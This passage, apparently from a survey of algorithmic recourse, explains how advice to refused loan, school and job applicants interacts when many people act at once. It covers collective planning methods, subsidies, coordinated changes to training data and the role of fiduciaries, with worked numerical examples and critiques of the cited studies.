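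A requirement that does more to improve applicants is not necessarily better for them. With such a requirement, the lender makes conditional offers to a wider range of applicants, but may also make the requirement stricter. In the example, an applicant with a 65% chance of being profitable gets a stricter requirement, while one with a 60% chance gets an easier one.

### Why a decision-maker might withhold advice

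The same model explains why a lender may offer recourse to some refused applicants but not others. Olckers and Walsh give the example of Apple, which invites some of the people it refuses a credit card to join its Path to Apple Card programme. The programme sets steps such as making payments on time or reducing debt. By January 2024, Apple had approved more than 200,000 people who completed it. This shows that recourse can operate on a large scale, but it doesn't show how many people tried and failed, or whether Apple now imposes conditions on people it would once have accepted.

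Advice can also help people cheat. In the model of Chen and colleagues, rejected applicants can either improve or falsely report a profile they know has succeeded. Each accepted applicant's profile, and each recommendation the lender gives, becomes public with a fixed probability, through a channel such as an online forum. Recommendations are especially useful to people who cheat because they describe profiles just good enough to pass.

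Chen and colleagues simulated this on law school, income and credit data, with a 70% chance that each profile or recommendation became public. Applicants either improved or cheated, whichever was easier, or did nothing if both were too hard. As the lender gave advice to more people, fewer improved and more cheated. A lender that wants more repayments and fewer defaults therefore has a reason to withhold advice, even from people who would have used it honestly. The simulated lender could not check what applicants reported, so a lender that verifies savings with a bank statement would have less reason to withhold advice.

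Subsidies reduced the problem by making improvement cheaper than cheating. When a third party paid the full cost of improving, nearly everyone chose to improve. But smaller subsidies sometimes widened the gap between social groups, because they mainly helped people whose costs were already low.

### When many people can gain together

One person's recourse does not always come at another's expense. If the hypothetical lender could fund eight loans, all five refused applicants could reach 60 and get one, and the applicants at 61, 63 and 66 would keep theirs. If the extra savings also made the five more likely to repay, the lender would have less reason to change its model or raise its cutoff. The results of König and colleagues support this, since improvement-focused recourse kept working after retraining even though everyone followed the advice.

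Even real improvement cannot get more people admitted when the number of places is fixed. If every applicant to a university with 100 places becomes a better student, the university still admits only 100. Applicants may benefit from what they learn, and the university from better students, but most of those promised a place for following the advice will not get one. A lender, by contrast, can make more loans as more applicants become creditworthy, if it can raise the money.

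## How can recommendations be planned so that they work when many people act?

A planner can compute everyone's recommendations together, so that each one allows for what the others will do. Altmeyer and colleagues proposed adding a second cost to the formula for individual recourse:

> minimise cost to the person + λ × cost to everyone else

Here λ sets the weight of the second cost, which is hard to measure. Newer methods penalise crowding, give each decision-maker a fixed number of places, or predict how far the cutoff will move.

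### Spreading people out

Individual advice sends people to the nearest profile that would succeed, so many of them may end up in the same place and compete there. Ehyaei, Shirali and Samadi (2025), in *Collective Counterfactual Explanations*, model this with an idea from population dynamics. In equilibrium, the number of people with each profile is proportional to the resources available to people with that profile. The method uses the people who already receive favourable decisions as its guide to the equilibrium, and tries to give the refused people a similar spread of profiles. In its simplest form, the objective is:

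> minimise average effort + λ × mismatch between the refused people's new profiles and the accepted people's profiles

The mismatch is a chi-squared divergence, which is a sum over every kind of profile. Each term is the squared difference between the profile's shares in the two groups, divided by its share among accepted people.

Suppose an employment agency advises 100 identical jobseekers. A one-month course would qualify them for bookkeeping and a three-month course for electrical work. The people already in work are split evenly between the two jobs. With λ = 1, the agency's options include:

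| Share sent on the long course | Average months of effort | Mismatch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A quarter | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Half | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Individual advice would send everyone to learn bookkeeping. The collective objective is lowest when a quarter of them train as electricians.

A rule that gives each profile a single destination can't produce this split, because the jobseekers all have the same profile. Ehyaei and colleagues therefore search for a transport plan, which can divide people with one profile among several destinations. They also let the plan count some refused people as more or less than one person, with a penalty, instead of requiring it to count each exactly once. This version, called unbalanced optimal transport, can be solved quickly, in time that grows with the number of refused people multiplied by the number of accepted people. Once the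 problem is solved, the planner can read each person's advice from the plan without another search. An extension adds intermediate steps between a person's present profile and the destination.

Ehyaei and colleagues list individual fairness among the benefits, meaning that similar people get similar advice. But a plan that splits identical people gives them different advice. In the example, 25 jobseekers must work three times as long as the other 75, and someone has to decide which 25.

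The experiments compared the method with up to six others, including that of Wachter and colleagues, on three real datasets and one synthetic one. They measured the cost of recourse, the cost of competition and the total. *Collective Counterfactual Explanations* reports that its method outperforms existing ones especially in meeting collective objectives, which is to be expected because the other methods don't pursue them. The comparison also relies on the researchers' own model of competition, so it can't show how much real competition would fall.

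The objective also does not limit the number of places, so even a well-spread population could include more qualified people than a decision-maker can accept. It further assumes that the current mix of accepted people is a good guide to where resources are. If a lender has rarely approved people with irregular incomes, the penalty discourages advice that would lead more applicants to qualify with such incomes.

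### Matching people to several decision-makers

*Your Recourse, My Loss?*, by Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi, focuses on limits on places when people could apply to several decision-makers. A central planner assigns each person to one decision-maker, whose advice the person then follows.

Suppose a second lender looks only at savings and requires 8 thousand. The five applicants from earlier sections would need the following extra savings, in thousands.

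| Applicant | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 3 |
| D | 7 | 7 |
| E | 1 | 5 |

The planner converts each cost, c, into a weight:

> weight = e^(−γc)

A place that requires no effort has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards zero as the effort rises, at a rate set by γ. With γ = 0.1, a place that requires saving 3 thousand has a weight of 0.74, and one that requires saving 5 thousand has a weight of 0.61.

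If both lenders had unlimited money, everyone would choose the easier option. The applicants would save 17 thousand in total and their weights would add up to 3.62. The paper calls this uncoordinated ideal "individual welfare". Social welfare is the highest sum that the planner can reach with the places available, and the welfare gap is the difference between the two. The planner can reduce the gap through three layers of optimisation.

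1. **Match people to the existing places.** If the first lender can make two loans and the second three, the best plan sends A and E to the first lender. B has to use the second lender and save 5 thousand instead of 3. The sum is 3.49, or 96% of the ideal.
2. **Redistribute the places.** The planner keeps the total at five loans but gives each lender as many as there are people who find it easiest to satisfy. The first lender now makes three loans and the second makes two, so B can use the first and the gap closes. If there are fewer places than people, the planner counts only the people with the highest weights.
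3. **Charge for redistribution.** Moving money or staff is disruptive, so the planner subtracts a penalty, β, for every place added to or taken from a decision-maker. Moving one loan changes both lenders' totals and costs 2β. In the example, this is worthwhile only if β is below about 0.067.

The researchers tested the layers on 200 people from a credit card dataset and 200 from COMPAS, a set of criminal justice records. They trained 15 models to act as decision-makers and made some stricter so that enough people would be refused by all 15. The 200 initial places were spread unevenly. The table shows social welfare as a share of the uncoordinated ideal.

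| Places | Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| As first assigned | 84.1% | 83.2% |
| Redistributed, with a penalty for changes | 94.8% | 93.1% |
| Redistributed freely | 100% | 100% |

These percentages measure how close people come to having their easiest option, not how many people succeed, since everyone has a place in all three rows. The 100% in the last row follows from the design, because a planner who can put 200 places anywhere can always give 200 people their first choice. The researchers conclude that most of the loss comes from poor allocation and not from scarcity, but they had ruled out scarcity by providing a place for everyone.

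The percentages also depend heavily on γ. In the credit data, the percentage for the original places was 100% when γ was zero, fell to its lowest point at about 1,000, and then rose again. The researchers set γ to 100, the middle of a range in which they found the curve informative. At that value, an extra 0.01 of cost reduces a weight by 63%.

A small test suggests that little redistribution may be needed. Eight people faced four decision-makers with 2, 4, 1 and 1 places, and the best matching reached 93% of the ideal. Moving two places, to give 1, 3, 1 and 3, raised this to 99%. But if the decision-makers were competing banks, one would have to give up customers so that another bank's applicants would not need to save as much. The method assumes that decision-makers have no preferences about whom they serve.

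### Does the fairer version help the person left out?

Now suppose the first lender can make three loans and the second only one. The planner gives the four loans to A, B, C and E. It leaves out D, who needs the largest change, because omitting the lowest weight always produces the highest sum.

*Your Recourse, My Loss?* notes that maximising the sum favours easy cases, and offers an inequality-averse version that raises each person's weight to a power α between 0 and 1 before adding the weights up. With a small α, an improvement counts for more when it goes to someone with a low weight.

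On the COMPAS data, reducing α from 1 to 0.01 lowered total welfare from about 5.95 to 5.75, a loss of 3.4%. The lowest weight among the people with a place doubled from about 0.06 to 0.12. With the γ of 50 used in this test, that doubling means the worst-off person's effort fell by only about a quarter, from 0.056 to 0.042. The test was also small, since a total of 5.75 with a minimum of 0.12 means that at most about 48 people had a place.

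The adjustment improves the worst matches, but it doesn't help D. Raising all the weights to the same power leaves their order unchanged, so D still has the lowest weight and gets no place, whatever the value of α. The reported minimum doesn't show that D is left out, because it covers only people who have a place. As α approaches zero, the objective approaches a rule that first fills as many places as possible and then maximises the product of the weights. The paper incorrectly describes this limit as the philosopher John Rawls's principle of doing the most for the worst-off. Giving D priority would require a different objective, such as one that reserves places for the people furthest from approval.

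### Setting targets and choosing who acts

When there is only one decision-maker and a fixed number of places, the planner can change what people aim for and who tries. Jabbari calls this a population-level recourse policy. It gives every refused person a target score and decides whether to recommend that they act. The objective is:

> minimise average cost − λ × validity

Validity is the share of all refused people who get a place after the cutoff has moved. The average cost also covers all refused people. It includes the effort of those who act and fail, and counts zero for those the policy does not advise.

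The three-loan example from the previous section shows how the choice depends on λ. The accepted applicants score 61, 63 and 66.

| Plan | Total extra savings | Who gains a loan | Who loses one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 0 | Nobody | Nobody |
| E reaches 62 | 2 thousand | E | 61 |
| A and E reach 64 | 8 thousand | A and E | 61 and 63 |
| A, B and E reach 67 | 17.5 thousand | A, B and E | 61, 63 and 66 |

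λ is the amount of extra saving, in thousands, that the planner will accept for one more success. If λ is below 2, the planner does best to advise nobody. Between 2 and 6, the planner should advise only E, and between 6 and 9.5, E and either A or B. Above 9.5, the planner should advise A, B and E. The best plan never includes advice for C or D, whatever the value of λ.

With thousands of applicants, the planner can't list every possible plan. It also can't easily tell whether a slightly higher target would improve the result, because a small change usually makes no difference until someone crosses the cutoff. The algorithm therefore treats acceptance as gradual during the search. With the default setting, a person exactly at the cutoff counts as half accepted, and a person whose score is 0.01 above it, on a scale from 0 to 1, counts as 73% accepted. The algorithm then works as follows.

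1. Find the highest score that each refused person can reach within a fixed limit on effort. Anyone who can't reach the old cutoff gets no advice.
2. Set provisional targets, and give each recommendation a strength between 0 and 1.
3. Predict everyone's new score, and find the cutoff at which the expected number of acceptances equals the number of places.
4. Calculate how a small change in the policy would affect cost and validity, including its effect on the cutoff.
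5. Adjust the policy and repeat, 500 times in the experiments. At the end, recommend action to everyone whose strength is at least one half.

The fourth step uses a result from calculus, the implicit function theorem. Suppose slightly higher targets would add two expected acceptances at the present cutoff, while raising the cutoff by one point would remove four. The cutoff must rise by half a point to keep expected acceptances equal to the number of places. The theorem gives this shift directly, by dividing the first effect by the second, so the algorithm can account for it when deciding which way to move the targets.

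### What the policies achieved

The tests compared four kinds of advice. The usual kind, which aims at the old cutoff, barely did better than no action. The second sets a common target, higher than the old cutoff, for everyone who can reach it within the effort limit. The other two set personal targets based on each person's features, and in one of them the planner also selects who should act.

Personal targets achieved the highest validity, but common targets often reached low and moderate levels of validity with less effort. When λ was 3, the average effort required of people advised under both approaches was between 0.51 and 0.58 with a common target and between 0.70 and 0.75 with personal ones. The maximum allowed was 0.75, the same as moving one numerical feature by three-quarters of a standard deviation. Personalisation here mostly meant asking people for nearly the maximum effort,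 rather than fitting advice to their circumstances.

Raising the effort limit can intensify this. In Californian census data, raising it from 0.25 to 1.5 under personal targets with selection increased validity from 9.6% to 51.4%, but average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. A common target with the higher limit achieved about the same validity with an effort of 0.61, so the personal policies could require much more effort for almost no extra success. Jabbari suggests that overfitting may be one reason, since these policies scored best on the data used to train them. The algorithm is also not guaranteed to find the best policy.

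Another advantage of common targets is that they limit who receives advice. A person who cannot reach the target gets none, so raising the target shrinks the group that competes.

When only half of the advised people in the German credit data acted, successes fell by about a third, while average effort halved from 0.493 to 0.246. Effort per success therefore fell by about a quarter.

However, these results count only the applicants who were originally refused. In the German data, that group was 60% of applicants, so the validity of 31.2% when everyone acted means that about 19% of all applicants gained a place. Places were fixed at 40% of applicants, so nearly half of the people originally accepted must have lost theirs. Jabbari acknowledges that this can happen, but the objective includes neither these losses nor any benefit to the decision-maker from accepting better-qualified people. A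 planner that counted both might choose a very different policy.

The benefits can be unequal too. On the Adult data, with personal targets and selection, the policy advised 83.9% of eligible men and 66.7% of eligible women to act, where "eligible" means able to reach the old cutoff within the effort limit. Compared with no action, men's chance of acceptance rose by 23.1 percentage points, about twice the 11.4-point rise for women. Refused men also made 1.7 times as much effort on average as refused women (0.276 against 0.161), partly because more of them received advice.

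The objective doesn't penalise such a gap. The policy uses features that people can't change, so it may use sex or features associated with it. A planner could limit the difference between groups, as Gupta and colleagues did for recourse distance, but would need to decide whether to equalise the share of people advised, the share who succeed or the effort required.

### Advice that lasts for several rounds

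Jabbari's policy covers a single round in which everyone reapplies together. In practice, some people need longer to act, and others give up. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) extends the simulation by Fonseca and colleagues, in which people who reapply compete with newcomers in every round. In the extended version, people who are refused may leave, and they are more likely to do so after repeated failures or when the recommended change is large. Those who stay may fail to make the change or wait before reapplying.

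The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns from the rewards. One part of the method sets a single target score in each round for everyone who was refused, based on the current applicants and the advice already given. The other part works out how each person can reach the target, and learns which features are easier to change.

The rewards depend on recourse reliability and feasibility. Recourse reliability, a measure from Fonseca and colleagues, is how often people who follow the advice get the promised outcome. Feasibility is the share of recently refused people who carry out their advice and return. High targets improve reliability but reduce feasibility, because more people fail, delay or leave.

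Recommendations that aimed at the last cutoff were only about 40% reliable. The learned targets could raise reliability to roughly 95%, but they lowered feasibility. They also gave better combinations of reliability and feasibility than adding a fixed safety margin to the last cutoff. The trade-off was worse when advice had to stay valid for five rounds instead of one, and when features were hard to change. The program learned from simulated people, and Ceccon and colleagues warn that if it learned from real applicants, it might give them poor advice while it was still learning. They suggest using records from an earlier recourse system instead, but few decision-makers are likely to have them.

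Giving everyone the same target is meant to promote equity, but it demands the most from the people who start furthest away. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments*, show how such differences can persist. In their model, the decision-maker selects a fixed share of candidates in each round, and the average profile of those selected determines how everyone is scored in the next. The candidates who were not selected improve in the direction the scoring rewards, and the cutoff rises as they do.

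The people selected first therefore set both the standard and the direction in which everyone else must compete. In the model's simplest version, effort grows with the square of the distance to the cutoff, so doubling a person's shortfall quadruples the effort they need. Improvement also becomes harder near a feature's ceiling, such as full marks in an exam. Yang and Zhu conclude that this process can amplify early differences and make them last. A single-round plan that advises only the people closest to the cutoff could add to the problem, because those people would help set the next standard.

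### What the planner has to know and control

All these methods need a planner who can see many people's data and whose aims those people can trust. Jabbari assumes that the decision-maker wants to help the people it refused. But a lender could replace validity with profit in the same calculation, and an applicant who received no advice couldn't tell which objective had excluded them. Chen and colleagues found that when decision-makers withhold advice in their own interest, the losses fall particularly on sensitive groups. An outside auditor would therefore need to see the objective and the list of people it excludes, as well as the advice.

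The planner also needs to know how much effort each change would take for each person. The matching method computes 3,000 effort values in advance for each large dataset, one for every pair of person and decision-maker. With γ at 100, overestimating a value by 0.01 cuts the pair's weight by 63%, which could send someone to the wrong lender. Jabbari's experiments measure effort as the distance between profiles and give everyone the same effort limit, so a person with little spare time may count as able to reach a target that is beyond them. Learning from people's successes and failures, as Ceccon and colleagues propose, would correct some errors, but their program learns one level of difficulty per feature for the whole population.

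Finally, people have to follow the plan, including those it leaves out. One of Jabbari's experiments, on synthetic data, suggests what happens if they do not. Everyone who was eligible pursued their target, even though the policy had told some people not to act. Validity rose only from 13.9% to 14.4%, while the average cost rose from 0.148 to 0.223 and the effort spent on failed attempts more than doubled, from 0.050 to 0.121.

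### Is it acceptable to leave some people without advice?

That experiment also gives the best argument for selective advice. Leaving some people out meant about five fewer successes per 1,000 refused people but cut the total effort by a third. Telling everyone to act would have led many to make sacrifices for nothing. If advice implies a promise, a decision-maker should not advise more people than it can accept.

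But the savings are an average, and giving up a chance is a personal decision. Someone who urgently needs a loan might reasonably choose to save for a year even if the chance of getting it were small. The planner's objective values every loan equally, so it can't account for this difference in need. Leaving people out also conflicts with Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's view that recourse should let people plan their lives, since someone who gets no recommendation has no basis for a plan.

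Choosing whom to leave out is a separate problem. If the planner always picks the people who need the least effort, D will be left out every time. D may be far from the cutoff because of past disadvantage, and the policy would then offer D less help for that same reason. The gap between men and women on the Adult data shows that a policy can treat people unequally without anyone intending it.

A decision-maker that withholds a recommendation can still give the reasons for the refusal, correct any errors, say how many places there are, and disclose that it has not advised everyone to compete for them. But coordinating applicants is harder if the decision-maker tells everyone the target. If all five applicants learn that a score of 62 would be enough for a loan, they may all compete for the same loan.

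The lender could avoid this by reserving the loan for E, on condition that E reaches 62, and telling the others that no more loans are available in this round. The others would then have no reason to compete, and E could rely on getting the loan after reaching 62. This is more honest than issuing five recommendations and hoping that most people ignore them. However, the lender would have to admit that it is taking the loan from the applicant at 61, who has done nothing wrong. Reserving a new loan would be easier to justify than reserving one that someone else already expects.

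The lender would also need a fair way to choose who gets the offer. Choosing E would require the least effort, because E needs to save only 2 thousand more. A lottery would give D the same chance as E, but the winner would have to save 4.8 thousand on average, and D would have to save 8 thousand if chosen.

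## When should a group or a public authority act instead of the individual?

Karimi and colleagues observed that a group may be able to change a law or other condition that no member could change alone, and so lower the recourse cost for all members. A public authority can also act directly by changing the law or paying part of the cost.

### Paying part of the cost

Suppose a public scheme matches one for one whatever extra the hypothetical lender's five refused applicants save. Each applicant then has to save only half of what they need, so their combined cost falls from 19 thousand to 9.5 thousand. The scheme pays the other 9.5 thousand, which leaves the total cost unchanged.

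The scheme could instead pay everything above a ceiling of 2.125 thousand per person, which would also cost it 9.5 thousand.

| Applicant | Pays alone | Pays with matching | Pays with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.5 | 2.125 |
| B | 3 | 1.5 | 2.125 |
| C | 5 | 2.5 | 2.125 |
| D | 7 | 3.5 | 2.125 |
| E | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 19 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The choice between matching and a ceiling matters most to D. If D can find only 3 thousand, matching raises D's score to 58 and the lender refuses D again, whereas the ceiling gets D a loan. But under a ceiling, someone who is 7 thousand short pays no more than someone who is 3 thousand short, so applicants have less reason to save in advance and more reason to hide their savings.

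Neither scheme helps if the number of loans is fixed. With only three loans, as in the earlier example, the public would spend 9.5 thousand without changing who gets a loan.

### When changing the model is not enough

Gupta and colleagues proposed training a model to equalise recourse between groups, which puts the burden on the decision-maker. A bank, for example, might have to give credit cards to people it would otherwise refuse. Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues argue in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) that a societal intervention, such as a subsidy or tax break for a disadvantaged group, may be a better response when the unfairness comes from social conditions.

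The main example from von Kügelgen and colleagues resembles the earlier one of two groups with equal approval rates but unequal recourse. A bank correctly approves everyone with an above-average income, but incomes in one group are spread twice as widely, so its refused members fall 1.60 units short of the cutoff on average, compared with 0.80 in the other group. They say the bank could make recourse perfectly fair only by approving everyone or nobody, which is true if both groups face the same cutoff. A lower cutoff for the widely spread group could close the gap, but the bank would have to approve about 96% of that group and only 50% of the other.

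They propose comparing public policies in four steps:

1. Write a causal model of how people come to have their present features.
2. Change the model to include a proposed policy, such as a subsidy for people below a certain income.
3. Simulate the population under the policy.
4. Compare the total amount paid out with the reduction in the gap between the groups' average recourse costs.

In the example, the most effective subsidy pays 1.5 units to everyone in the widely spread group who is more than 1.5 units short. This cuts the gap between the groups from 0.80 to about 0.12. By design, the subsidy reduces the extra income people still need without getting anyone approved.

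We can't use this comparison to decide who should get the money. Since nobody crosses the cutoff, each unit of subsidy lowers the group's average shortfall by the same amount, whoever receives it. Large payments to a few people can therefore lower the average as much as small payments to many. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest choosing recipients at random when the budget is too small to give everyone a useful amount, or targeting people whose recourse cost depends most on their group.

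To find such people, they compare each person with "counterfactual twins", which have the features the person would have had in a different group. They tried this on 80 people from the Adult census data who had an unfavourable prediction, ten from each combination of sex, age and nationality. The model did not use those three characteristics. The cost for a person and a twin differed by 24.3 on average and by 61.5 at most.

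The largest difference involved an older woman from outside the US. Her lowest-scoring option on the paper's measure of effort was to work 92 hours a week instead of 25, which scored 67. Her twin, an older man from the US, could attend professional school and take a private-sector job, which scored 5.5. These scores greatly exaggerate the difference in effort, because the measure counts one more weekly hour of work about the same as one more level of education. The difference in advice is more informative, though it depends on an assumed causal model. The paper does not test a subsidy on this data, so the case study does not show whether a public policy would reduce the disparity.

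Changing the model can have drawbacks too. In simulations, von Kügelgen and colleagues removed every feature that the protected characteristic influenced, which gave each person and their twin the same recourse cost but cut accuracy from roughly 90% to between 58% and 67%. Another version stayed accurate by using the part of each feature that group membership did not cause, but the researchers knew that part only because they had written the simulation. Both versions also assume that every group can take the same actions at the same cost. If the law bars a group from a job, a lender can't restore that option by retraining its model.

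Who should act therefore depends on the source of the problem. If a model rejects people who would have repaid, as in Boxer and Neill's mortgage simulation, the lender should correct it, because a subsidy would make the public pay for the lender's mistake. If the rejections are accurate and people have no realistic way to improve their position, the case for public action is stronger.

### Sharing responsibility with a social planner

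Budde and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their work on what individuals can change. They call for affected people to share the burden with governments or "social planners", because many of the applicants they simulated had no plausible remedy. They cite the subsidy framework of von Kügelgen and colleagues as a way to do this. Such a planner can spend money to reduce the effort people need to make, as well as coordinate their efforts like the planners in the previous section.

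Budde and colleagues want to extend the framework from equality between groups to equal opportunity for each individual. This is much more demanding, because two groups can have the same average cost of recourse while some members of both have no recourse. The planner would also need to know what each person can change.

That information becomes less reliable once money depends on it. Budde and colleagues assume that people describe their limits truthfully when they ask for advice, since a false answer would only get them worse advice. But if the government pays for whatever a person says they can't do, people can gain by exaggerating. Budde and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend studying it with game theory. They add that such schemes reallocate public resources and so require public and political engagement.

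### Changing a model through its training data

Affected people can sometimes act as a group without waiting for a government or the decision-maker. If the decision-maker regularly retrains its model, they can influence future decisions by coordinating changes to the data the model learns from.

*Online Algorithmic Recourse by Collective Action* (Creager and Zemel, 2021) describes a hypothetical school district that uses a model to assign pupils to two high schools. The first school offers more advanced courses, and its successful pupils tend to have done many extracurricular activities, partly because their neighbourhood has more sports facilities. The model therefore sends ambitious pupils from the other neighbourhood to the second school. If the first school's current pupils all under-report their activities, the model may stop relying on activities when the district retrains it. The next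 year's applicants would then benefit without changing anything themselves.

Creager and Zemel express this as a problem with two levels:

> choose the helpers' changes so that the retrained model is as close as possible to giving the desired decision, with each helper changing their features by at most ε

The helpers have to predict the inner level, which is the retraining. Creager and Zemel tested the idea on measurements of 150 flowers and 60,000 images of handwritten digits, using a simple model that assigns each item to the class with the nearest average. For every value of ε they tried, changing the training data moved the model's output closer to the desired one than changing the item itself did.

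However, the comparison favours the group because one individual could move by ε, while every person in the training data could move by that much. Creager and Zemel also assumed that the helpers knew how the model learned, and did not consider whether real people could make the changes.

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) examined how large a group needs to be to influence a platform's model. In their theory, the group pools its members' data and tells each member what to change. They tested this by training a language model more than 2,000 times to identify skills in tens of thousands of freelancers' résumés. They concluded that a group making up a very small share of a platform's users can have significant control over its model.

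How large a group must be depends on its goal. Suppose a lender's model predicts whichever outcome is more common among past borrowers with the same profile. Among borrowers with short job histories, 500 defaulted and 300 repaid, so the model predicts default. To reverse that prediction, more than 200 other borrowers who repaid would have to report short job histories. Far fewer would be enough to make the model approve anyone with a marker that hardly appears in other people's records, such as an unusual phrase in an application.

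Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, describe this difference between creating a new association and removing an existing one. They also show what happens when several groups act on one model. Suppose four groups of 60 borrowers each try to change the lender's prediction:

- If all four report short job histories, they have 240 records between them and succeed.
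- If each group works on a different profile, it has only its own 60 records to rely on.
- If the groups try to attach different outcomes to the same profile, they can cancel one another out.

Battiloro and colleagues calculated how much success their theory could guarantee in simulations with up to two million records. When two groups had conflicting aims, one of them needed 31,000 to 36,000 records, less than 2% of the data, to guarantee a success rate of just 10%. In another simulation, four groups together controlled 40% of the data. When they were similar in size and had the same aim, their average guaranteed success rate was 97%, but when their aims differed it was close to zero. These are minimums, so the groups might do better in practice. The guarantees held in 118 of 120 checks on models trained with simulated or US census data, although in some of these they were too weak to be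 informative.

Conflict between groups also reduced success in tests on text classification and recommendation systems. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) reports that a group's success rate could fall from nearly 100% when it acted alone to almost 25% when a second group was active.

Organisation is therefore as important as the number of members. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) shows how a group can use some of its members' data to work out which change would be most effective before the rest act. But members also have a reason to leave the work to others, since everyone affected benefits from a better model whether or not they took part. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) discusses this free-rider problem. Battiloro and colleagues cite evidence that differentially private training, a privacy protection that limits the influence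 of any one record on a model, can also make collective action less effective.

This approach is hard to use for recourse for two reasons. First, refused applicants may not be in the training data, because a lender never learns whether they would have repaid. They then depend on people the lender accepted, just as the pupils in the example depend on those already at the better-equipped school. Second, the examples rely on false information. Misstating a job history to a lender is more serious than under-reporting sports activities, because it could be fraud and could lead the model to approve people who will default. Withholding data in a coordinated "data strike" avoids lying, though it gives the group less control over what the model learns. Campaigning for the decision-maker to drop an unfair feature is more open, and makes more sense where the decision-maker is willing to listen.

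### Does recourse distract from deeper problems?

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano consider the objection that recourse distracts from precarity, a condition in which a small setback can cost someone their job, home or healthcare. They cite a New Jersey study in which 42% of people with a suspended driving licence reported losing their jobs, and 45% of those could not find another. Advice on how to get a loan doesn't remove this insecurity. It also gives people in this position another task, and disadvantaged people probably need recourse most often and have the least time, money and energy to pursue it.

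Telling someone how to reverse a decision may also imply that they are to blame if they fail to do so. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the example of a would-be pilot with poor eyesight whose only option is risky surgery. Budde and colleagues warn that recourse can make structural disadvantage look like individual failure.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reply that society can reduce precarity and improve recourse at the same time. They add that recourse already exists and is unequally distributed. Wealthy people can hire a lawyer to get rid of a parking ticket, and well-connected people can call in a favour to get a job. Ignoring recourse would leave those advantages in place.

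The second reply is a good argument for wider access to recourse, but not for every form of it. The wealthy driver has a lawyer who does most of the work, whereas D, who gets a letter saying to save another 7 thousand, has to do all of it. The first reply is also weaker if a decision-maker or government can cite such letters as proof that it has dealt with the problem.

### Counting the people who face excessive costs

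Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose a limit on how burdensome a recommended action can be. If even the easiest action exceeds the limit, the notice should tell the person that recourse is probably too burdensome, and should describe the action as an explanation rather than a recommendation. The decision-maker can then track the share of people for whom this happens. A high share would suggest a society-wide problem that needs structural reform.

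With a cap of 4 thousand, C and D are over the limit, which is 40% of the five applicants. Matched savings would reduce this to zero, since D would pay only 3.5 thousand. The count can therefore also help evaluate a public scheme. It should include people who have no feasible action, or the worst cases will be missing.

The result depends heavily on the cap. With a cap of 8 thousand, nobody would be over it even without a public scheme, so a lender that set its own cap could hide the problem by choosing a high one. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want panels of affected people and relevant experts, not software designers alone, to decide which actions are realistic. The same panels could set the cap, and a public authority could collect the counts from all lenders.

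A high count doesn't identify the cause or who should pay. If the lender's cutoff is stricter than it needs to be to avoid defaults, the lender should lower it. If the cutoff is justified and wages are too low for people to save, the remedy is public policy, and elected representatives should decide how much to spend and on whom.

Reform may take years, but C and D need an answer now. The notice should keep the full details, since one of them may be over the cap only because of an error in the lender's file.

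## How does recourse change when someone else acts for the affected person?

Making recourse easier helps only people who can seek it. A child, or an adult too ill to read a lender's letter, needs someone else to seek it for them. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that recourse has to allow for this, starting from why recourse is valuable.

### Why recourse has to survive misfortune

The philosopher Philip Pettit calls a good "modally robust" if it delivers a benefit across a range of possible situations, including ones that never arise. Friendship is such a good because a friend treats someone well now and would still do so if that person fell on hard times. A fair-weather friend offers the same treatment today without that assurance. Institutions can provide robust goods too. A fail-safe nuclear reactor, for example, supplies power safely and would remain safe if a part broke or an operator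 made a mistake.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano apply this idea to recourse in three steps.

1. People can make long plans only if they trust that they can put a refusal right, as in the earlier example of someone who needs a loan to buy a car to get to work.
2. Getting one decision reversed does not give them that trust. They need to know that they could get decisions reversed in many different circumstances, which makes recourse a robust good.
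3. Some misfortunes take away a person's ability to act. If only the affected person can exercise recourse, it fails in exactly those circumstances.

Pettit's account assumes that consequences make actions right or wrong. For readers who reject this, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano offer a second argument, based on human dignity. In the tradition of Immanuel Kant, dignity rests on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life, and both require planning.

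Their example for the third step is a hospital patient on a morphine drip who can concentrate for only a few hours a day. A health insurer has labelled the patient's treatment "non-routine" and refuses to pay. The family knows that the bill could bankrupt the patient unless someone gets the label changed. If relatives could not act, a person might reasonably refuse treatment for fear of being unable to deal with the insurer while recovering. (The survey by Karimi and colleagues cites this paper for the case of a relative choosing a patient's treatment, but in the original the relatives are disputing a refusal to pay.)

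A decision-maker could suspend its deadlines until the patient recovers, which might be enough for a short illness but would not help a small child or a person with advanced dementia. Informal help isn't enough either, because it depends on whether the patient happens to have someone like a devoted sister. That is a good reason to give representatives a formal role.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano therefore recommend that every system offering recourse let fiduciaries act for the affected person. A fiduciary could be a family member, someone with power of attorney, or someone a court or other body appoints. The recommendation is aimed at helping children, the elderly, people with disabilities, undocumented people and people with less education.

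These groups need different kinds of help. A baby needs someone to make every decision, while an adult with little schooling may only want help with a letter. The argument about lost capacity applies directly to the baby. The argument for helping the adult is that the system is complicated and hard to use. Whether a representative may ever overrule such an adult is a separate moral question.

Alfano gave a large-scale example of this difficulty in a 2023 summary of the argument he made with Venkatasubramanian. Robodebt, an automated scheme in Australia, falsely accused nearly half a million people of welfare fraud, and many of them lacked the legal and technical knowledge to show what had gone wrong. Alfano called for independent authorities to audit such systems, with a fiduciary mandate to protect everyone the systems might affect. Such an auditor could stop a faulty scheme, but individuals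 would still need someone to get their debts cancelled.

### What changes in the formula

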